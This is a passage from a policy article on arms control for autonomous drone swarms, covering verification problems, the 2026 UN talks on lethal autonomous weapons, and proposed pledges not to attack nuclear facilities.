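A treaty could limit swarms without classing them as weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors would have difficulty verifying compliance either way. Kallenborn writes that full autonomy exists mainly in code, so inspectors who found a warehouse of small drones, unlike those who found a tank of sarin, would have little proof that they had found a prohibited weapon.

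He proposes counting drones instead of inspecting code. Researchers would work out how many armed drones people can control, and governments would treat any larger swarm as autonomous. But drones flying preset routes can be just as numerous without choosing any targets. He also concedes that under a limit of 1,000, an enemy might build a swarm of 999. It could build ten such swarms and join them with a software update on the day of the attack.

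Kallenborn also suggests examining drones that defenders have shot down. This could expose a violation after an attack, if the memory chip survived and the owner had not encrypted its data. Even then, the code might show that the drone could choose its own target, but not whether a person had approved the one it attacked. He proposes built-in controls as well, such as a firing authorisation kept physically separate from the drone's other systems. Such hardware is harder to change than code, but a government could build a second batch of drones without it.

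### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiations cover autonomous weapons whether they are used singly or in swarms. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons" and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A swarm or a single drone could fit this description, but even a swarm of 10,000 drones would fall outside it if a person selected every target.

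On 5 September 2026 the countries agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They left open whether it would become a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text should not serve even as a step towards a binding agreement. Turkey also said that the references to human control and judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Other governments had accepted the same wording in the hope of a treaty.

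Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate from the experts' text by August. In November, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that 98 states supported a binding agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian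 opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the United States and Russia, whose nuclear forces are among those that swarms might threaten, would probably not join. Such a treaty might also weaken under military pressure. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, have recently left the landmine treaty.

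A treaty that required only human control of swarms would do little for nuclear stability, even if every country joined, because an attack on an early-warning radar would be just as alarming if a person had approved it.

### Pledges not to attack nuclear forces

The nuclear powers have no treaty of their own for dealing with swarms. New START allowed Russia or the United States to raise the emergence of a new kind of strategic offensive weapon in a joint commission. The treaty expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it, so the two countries have lost that channel along with the limits on their missiles and bombers.

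Countries could instead agree on what not to attack. Gottemoeller proposed in Foreign Affairs that they pledge not to strike nuclear power plants or military nuclear facilities. Nuclear powers could begin with the areas around stored warheads and then expand the pledge to all their military nuclear sites, and other countries could join later. She wants to extend the taboo on using nuclear weapons to conventional attacks on nuclear targets.

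A pledge of this kind avoids most of the problems of a treaty on swarms. Nobody would have to count drones or inspect their software, and the pledge would cover a dozen drones launched from a lorry as well as a salvo of missiles. A violation would usually be visible, although the victim might struggle to prove who launched the drones.

The closest existing model is a 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan, under which they exchange lists every New Year's Day of the nuclear installations that neither may attack. They have kept doing so through several crises, which suggests that enemies can keep a modest promise. But the agreement covers reactors, fuel plants and stores of radioactive material, not missile units or air bases, so India's attacks on Pakistani air bases in May 2025 did not clearly break it.

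The military objection is that many nuclear forces also fight conventional wars. A pledge that covered Russia's bombers, for example, would have let them keep striking Ukrainian cities from bases that Ukraine had promised not to attack. Such a pledge would also reward governments for putting conventional missiles beside nuclear ones, or for building more dual-capable weapons like the Iskander and the DF-26. Gottemoeller argues that non-nuclear states would still benefit, because the pledge would reduce the risk of unintended escalation and of a radiological disaster. But a country under attack every night might reasonably care more about stopping the bombers.

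Commanders in nuclear-armed countries would also object to a pledge not to attack nuclear weapons. Some American strategists want to be able to destroy Chinese or Russian nuclear weapons without using nuclear weapons themselves, and the pledge would rule that out. Listing silos and submarine bases would reveal little, because their locations are already known, but listing mobile launchers' hiding places would help an attacker find them.

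Negotiators could answer part of the objection with an exception for forces taking part in a conventional war. The laws of war already contain a similar exception, under which a nuclear power station loses its special protection if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. With such an exception, Ukraine could still have attacked the bombers, while silos, stored warheads and missile submarines in port would stay protected. Warning radars would be harder to classify, since Ukrainian and American officials disagreed about whether the ones Ukraine attacked in 2024 had any part in the war.
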